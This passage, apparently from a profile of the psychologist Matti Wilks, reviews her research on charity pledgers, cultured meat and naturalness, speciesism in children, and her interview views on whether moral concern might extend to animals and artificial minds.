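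The pledgers were also better at recognising fear in photographs of faces, as Marsh had found with kidney donors. This complicates Wilks's guess that strong feeling and reasoning are separate routes to unusual concern, because the pledgers did better on measures related to both. The researchers found no clear difference in self-reported empathy and compassion, so those reports do not settle the question.

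Wilks and her co-authors expected pledgers to be more inclined to search for the best possible option whenever they make a choice, but pledgers were less inclined to do so. This is surprising because they have joined an organisation that encourages them to find the most effective charities. Perhaps someone can compare charities carefully and still settle for the first good enough option when buying everyday things.

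The researchers did not measure income or social class, which is a serious gap in the comparison. People with money to spare can more easily pledge a tenth of their income, and if they also differ in education, that might explain some of the difference in thinking styles. As with Marsh's kidney donors, the direction of cause is also uncertain, since people may come to care about distant strangers and animals after spending time with other pledgers.

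Wilks is a trustee of the charity, which would benefit from favorable findings about its members. The paper did report the failed prediction and the unclear result on empathy, but a replication by researchers without ties to the charity would still be useful, preferably one that measures income.

### Cultured meat and natural food

*Meat and morality* (Wilks, Crimston and Hornsey, 2024) examined how people's moral values relate to their attitudes to cultured meat. People who cared more about purity viewed it more negatively, but caring about harm had no consistent relationship with attitudes, even though cultured meat could spare animals. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Morals are key to views on lab-grown meat*, the purity result held when the researchers took age, politics and socio-economic status into account.

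Part of this result is close to circular. The University of Edinburgh describes the people who valued purity as those who said that living a natural life was morally important to them, so it is not surprising that they were more likely to call meat from a laboratory unnatural. The lack of a link with harm is more informative, because advocates often present cultured meat as a way to reduce harm to animals and the environment. One possible reason is that people who care about harm disagree about its effects. Some may think of the animals cultured meat would spare, and others of the farmers who would lose their livelihoods, a worry that Wilks says often comes up in interviews.

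Wilks, Matthew Hornsey and Bloom had earlier surveyed 904 people to find out what people mean when they call cultured meat "unnatural" (*What does it mean to say that cultured meat is unnatural?*, 2021). The judgement was associated with disgust and fear, and the researchers found little evidence that people had reached it by reasoning. Wilks has also found that people who are more easily disgusted or more distrustful are more likely to reject cultured meat, and to oppose it on absolute moral grounds.

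The magazine Yale Scientific reports that survey participants rated grinding as the least natural step in making cultured meat, although it is the only step also used in ordinary meat production. If people were comparing the process with conventional farming, grinding should have seemed the most natural step. Beliefs about safety were the most closely related to perceived unnaturalness.

Disgust may lead people to call cultured meat unnatural, but Wilks suspects that people often call something unnatural to justify a dislike they already have. A one-time survey cannot show whether either account is right. Siegrist and Hartmann (2020), in *Perceived naturalness, disgust, trust and food neophobia*, examined similar factors in ten countries, along with food neophobia, a reluctance to try unfamiliar foods. Food neophobia is a useful addition to Wilks's list because cultured meat is unfamiliar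 to almost everyone.

If feelings drive the objection to cultured meat, explaining the science may not help. Wilks told the Sentience Institute that describing the technology behind cultured meat tends to make people more accepting of farmed meat. One study tried several ways to reduce worries about naturalness, and only pointing out how unnatural factory farming is had any effect, which was small. But Wilks also mentioned research in which people who understood genetically modified food better saw it less negatively, so information can sometimes help.

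A preference for natural things is sometimes less irrational than it looks. People often choose a natural product over a synthetic one even when researchers tell them that the two are identical. In a study of vitamin C that Wilks described, further questions showed that people did not believe this. Someone who thinks the synthetic vitamin is different is wrong about the chemistry but consistent in preferring the natural one. Wilks avoids defining "natural" in her research because people struggle to say what they mean by it and seem to change the meaning from case to case.

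In *Children prefer natural food, too* (2022), Wilks found that children as young as five overwhelmingly preferred an apple grown on a tree to one made in a laboratory. Like adults, the children thought adding chemicals made food less natural than freezing did.

Because the strong preference for humans in the boat experiments appears so late, Wilks suspects that people learn it from those around them. By the same reasoning, a preference that is already strong at five might depend less on social learning, yet she believes that culture has a large influence on what people consider natural. The two ideas are compatible if children learn about food sooner than they learn how humans use animals, which is plausible because parents often talk to them about food. Five-year-olds also know that apples grow on trees, so a child who turns down one from a laboratory may be avoiding something strange without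 having any idea of naturalness.

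## Views stated in interviews on animals, AI and widening moral concern

Interviewers often ask Wilks about her own moral views as well as her results. She answered most fully in an interview that the Sentience Institute published in January 2023. She had discussed some of the same topics in April 2021 with Sentientism, a project that promotes compassion for every being that can feel. The notes for that conversation, *Children are much less speciesist than adults*, do not always show who made each point, so the 2023 interview is a more reliable guide to her views.

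Her interviews in 2025 were mainly about children and animals. On Knowing Animals that August, she discussed the review of how the moral circle narrows and recommended *The Ethics of What We Eat*, by Singer and Jim Mason. The opinions on AI below come from the interview published in 2023. She probably gave it in November 2022, because she said the first American clearance of cultured meat, which came that month, had happened a couple of days earlier. That was before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and she may have changed her mind since.

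### Why suffering comes first

Wilks starts from the fact that some beings have experiences, and that these can be bad. She told the Sentience Institute that even if nothing truly matters, a being's experiences probably matter to that being. The 2021 notes contain the same idea, along with uncertainty about whether there are any moral truths. But a pig's pain can matter to the pig without giving anyone else a reason to prevent it. Wilks, who had begun with her reminder that she is not a philosopher, did not try to argue that others have such a reason.

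She values wellbeing too, but finds suffering more salient. The interviewer asked whether this made her a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. She leans that way "a little" but worries about the label because of the view's extreme implications. The best known is that, if only suffering counted, painlessly ending all life would be good because nobody would be left to suffer.

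Wilks prefers something like a logarithmic scale, on which suffering increasingly outweighs wellbeing as it becomes more extreme. A good dinner might make up for a mild headache, but no number of good dinners would easily make up for torture.

She also agreed with the interviewer that whether a being's suffering counts should not depend on its species or what it is made of. She guessed that few animals have mental, as opposed to physical, pleasures and pains. She found it easier to imagine these in a digital mind with advanced decision-making abilities, but warned that such a mind might only appear to people to have them. Her caution is sensible, since a chess program makes advanced decisions and presumably feels nothing.

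Her own life fits these views. According to Sentientism, she grew up vegetarian and became an "outraged" activist at 15 or 16, and its profile describes her as vegan. Her biography for The Deal With Animals' *Attitudes Towards Animals with Matti Wilks* (2022) gives her interest as "understanding (and overcoming!)" the psychological barriers to ethical behaviour. She clearly wants people to care more about animals, which is relevant when she goes beyond reporting an experiment and suggests what people should do about it.

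### Artificial minds

Wilks expects people to care about an AI for many of the same reasons they care about an animal. Children value an animal more if it seems beautiful, good or intelligent, and people might also care more about an AI that seemed intelligent and kind. She is less sure that beauty would help. A robot that looks almost human can seem eerie, an effect called the uncanny valley, so a very beautiful and humanlike robot might put people off.

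Contact could also help. Pleasant contact with another group tends to reduce prejudice against it, and researchers have begun to apply this idea to animals. Wilks thinks contact would help a lot with artificial minds, as long as it is positive. That condition may be hard to meet, because one bad chatbot could undo the effect of a lot of pleasant contact with others. *The AI Double Standard: Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One* (2024) cites an earlier finding that an AI's failure affects opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure affects opinions of other people.

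AI also differs from animals because people wonder whether it might become a social partner or a rival. Wilks mentioned one study in which robots brought people together, because other humans seemed more alike by comparison, and another in which exposure to AI at work increased prejudice. She thinks the result depends on where people draw the line between "us" and "them". Workers may feel closer to foreign colleagues if they see robots as the outsiders, but may turn against those colleagues if they feel threatened.

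Wilks expects the barriers to moral concern to be higher for AI than for animals. If researchers showed that a dog was unusually intelligent, people might become more willing to give it moral standing, partly because it is made of the same stuff as they are. Many people would struggle to believe that an equally intelligent AI could be sentient, because it is so different from them.

The later ratings of 26 entities, in which every AI scored below an ant for moral patiency, are consistent with this prediction. But participants also thought the AIs could feel very little, so the ratings cannot show how much of the gap is due to what the AIs are made of. A better test would ask people to rate two beings with the same behaviour and abilities, one made of living tissue and the other of silicon.

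Wilks thought people would probably also think less of a digital mind because it seems unnatural. But she suspected that worries about naturalness mostly concern the body, as with food, medicine, sex and reproductive technology, and most AI systems are outside the body. She wondered whether people would react differently to someone who had replaced parts of their brain with computers than to a wholly separate AI. If she is right about the body, people might find the person with the altered brain more unnatural and disturbing than the AI, even though that person is much more human.

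She had no good data for this. She also recalled work by the psychologist Hal Herzog in which people saw an animal with a single altered gene as much less natural than a domesticated one, although domestication changes far more genes. That example counts against her idea, since people can evidently find an animal unnatural without being asked to eat it.

Wilks's last worry about AI comes from research on eating meat. People who have just eaten meat, or who expect to, tend to see less mind in animals. She predicts that anyone with a motive not to care about AI will use any doubt about its sentience as an excuse. A chatbot's sentience is much easier to doubt than a pig's, so the motive should have more effect with AI.

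The prediction is plausible, but doubt can be reasonable even when people have a motive for it. Someone who wants to use a chatbot without guilt may still be right that it feels nothing. Some people have the opposite motive. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, for example, may want to believe that it cares about him.

Wilks took no position in the 2023 interview on AI catastrophe, alignment or regulation.

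### Whether concern spreads from animals to AI

If the same things make people care about animals and AI, a campaign for animals might help AI too. Wilks thinks people who care about one distant group generally care more about others, and that methods that increase concern for animals would probably also work for artificial minds. She pointed to research by the psychologist Adam Waytz in which people on the political left had wider moral circles than people on the right.

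She also named the best evidence against a simple version of this hope, a 2021 paper by Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos called *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*. Across its three studies, which had 985 participants in total, more than a third of people valued nature, meaning animals and ecosystems, above marginalised or stigmatised groups of humans. These "tree-huggers" had no more moral concern in total than the "human-lovers", who had the opposite preference. The tree-huggers were more inclined to see minds in animals and less inclined to see them in human outgroups.

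A person can care a great deal about whales and very little about prisoners, so persuading people to care more about animals won't necessarily lead them to care more about every other neglected group. AI might be one of the groups left out.

A much larger project led by Kyle Fiore Law, with Rottman and Crimston among its authors, has since modified this account somewhat. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of 7,443 students and 640,178 people in nationally representative samples. At least 25% valued nature over humans and about 35% valued humans over nature. Those who valued nature over humans showed somewhat more bias against outgroups, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans.

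Both projects compared nature with humans, so they cannot show whether concern spreads from animals to machines. *The AI Double Standard* describes more relevant evidence from Chernyak and Gary, who found that children with a dog at home treated robot dogs better than other children did. This may be concern for animals spreading to a machine, or the children may just have learned how to behave around anything shaped like a dog, which would not lead them to treat a chatbot better.

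Wilks's experiments on imagining the feelings of a pig or an emulation did not settle whether concern for animals spreads to AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Groups*, reports that the estimated indirect benefits extended from the pig to all nonhuman animals and from the emulation to all artificial entities. But to show spread from animals to AI, an experiment would have to change people's attitudes to the pig and then measure their attitudes to the emulation.

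### Caring a little more

Wilks concludes from her work on speciesism that people should care about animals "a little bit more", especially those that humans treat worst, though people who hear about the work often take it to mean that humans and animals should count equally. Her conclusion seems to conflict with her view that it does not matter who is suffering. On that view, a pig's pain would count as much as an equally bad human pain, which would demand far more than a slight increase in concern.

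The two views are compatible if the small increase is a practical target. Equal concern for equal pain also does not require valuing a pig's life as highly as a person's, because a life can contain more than pain and its absence. Wilks did not say in the interview whether she thinks full equality would be right if people could manage it.

Wilks is also unconvinced by the objection that widening the moral circle dilutes concern for those at its centre. She seeks only a slight increase in concern for animals, so she thinks few people would have to love their friends and family much less. Even some dilution need not be bad, in her view, as long as nobody neglects their own child to save children abroad. She concedes that there are exceptions, such as the people in Larissa MacFarquhar's book *Strangers Drowning* who make extreme sacrifices for others, but thinks they are very rare.

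Tree-huggers and human-lovers had equal totals of moral concern, but that finding compares different people at one time. It does not show dilution, in which a person has a fixed amount of concern to share out and so starts caring less about refugees when they start caring about whales. The results of Law and colleagues give some support to Wilks's optimism.

Wilks thinks the main obstacle to wider moral concern is how much it demands of people. She expects that people's moral circles would be less restrictive if they could hand out unlimited "moral concern points". In her view, most people do not want animals to suffer, but they want to eat them or test products on them, or feel they lack the resources to help. She thinks the remedy would be to make caring less demanding, or make it seem so, but she had no concrete plan for doing this.

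The Sentientism notes from 2021 contain a similar argument that activists should stop asking people to do "the hard moral work". Cultured meat would let people keep eating what they enjoy without the harm to animals, and once their behaviour had changed, their attitudes might follow. This order makes sense if people deny animal minds partly to excuse eating meat, since someone who no longer eats farmed animals has less reason to deny that they have minds.

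Reluctance to make sacrifices cannot be the whole explanation, though. Participants who rated 26 entities could have given every AI and every animal 100 out of 100 for moral concern without giving anything up, and they did not. Some may have thought about what such a rating would commit them to, but more likely many believed that a vacuum cleaner deserves no moral concern.

Wilks was more hopeful about compassion training because of a trial by her former supervisor. In *A Brief Compassion Focused Therapy Intervention Can Increase Moral Expansiveness*, Kirby, Hoang and Crimston randomly assigned 102 people, 87 of them women, to a brief seminar on compassion or a waiting list. Wilks called it the first study she had come across with a real effect on the moral circle, rather than a change produced by wording, such as asking people whom to exclude instead of include.

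Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of unusually kind people with everyone else. But people who had just attended a seminar on compassion could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for, more easily than people still on the waiting list. Comparing them with people who attended a seminar on another subject would help rule out this explanation.

### Teaching children

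If children are less speciesist than adults, an obvious strategy is to influence them before their views change. Wilks sees the appeal, since children are more open to caring about animals and machines, but she warned that the idea raises "really big ethics questions" because it could set children against their families' values. For example, a child persuaded at school that eating meat is wrong may have parents who disagree and who buy the food.

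She has met a mild form of this problem in her own research. Some parents were shocked when their child chose to save two dogs over one person. Most accepted it once the researchers explained that other children of that age do the same. Those parents had agreed to a short experiment to find out what their child thought, and they would have much better grounds for objecting to a campaign to change what children think.

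Wilks does not know when between about 11 and 18 the preference for humans becomes strong, though she expects it to happen gradually. If teenagers learn it from the society around them, lessons at the age of seven may not last. A campaign aimed at children would need to follow them into adulthood to find out, and it might cause trouble at home in the meantime.

Wilks suggested using the children's answers to start conversations with adults. When someone posted the boat study on Reddit, many people argued about whom they would save. Wilks thought some of them might never have considered that young children may not put humans first, a tendency they assumed had evolved. This could lead people to question the habit, though young children also believe many things that adults are right to give up.

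### Building an academic field

The interviewer asked Wilks about the Sentience Institute's new focus on building academic research on digital minds. She called this strategy probably necessary but not sufficient. She argued that once academics accept a subject, journalists write about it and the public starts to think about it, and she gave the news site Vox's articles on the moral circle as an example. But she said advocates would still have to talk to the public directly.

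Academic acceptance does not reliably change what people feel, as genetically modified food shows. Scientists have studied it extensively and mostly consider the approved products safe, yet Wilks noted that public attitudes have been consistently negative for almost 30 years. A serious research field might also conclude that current AI systems have no moral standing.

Wilks also said it would help her as a researcher if organisations outside universities tested which interventions change behaviour, even when the results are of little theoretical interest, because universities tend to reward work that contributes to theory. She would also welcome advice on presenting her more abstract findings so that advocates could use them.
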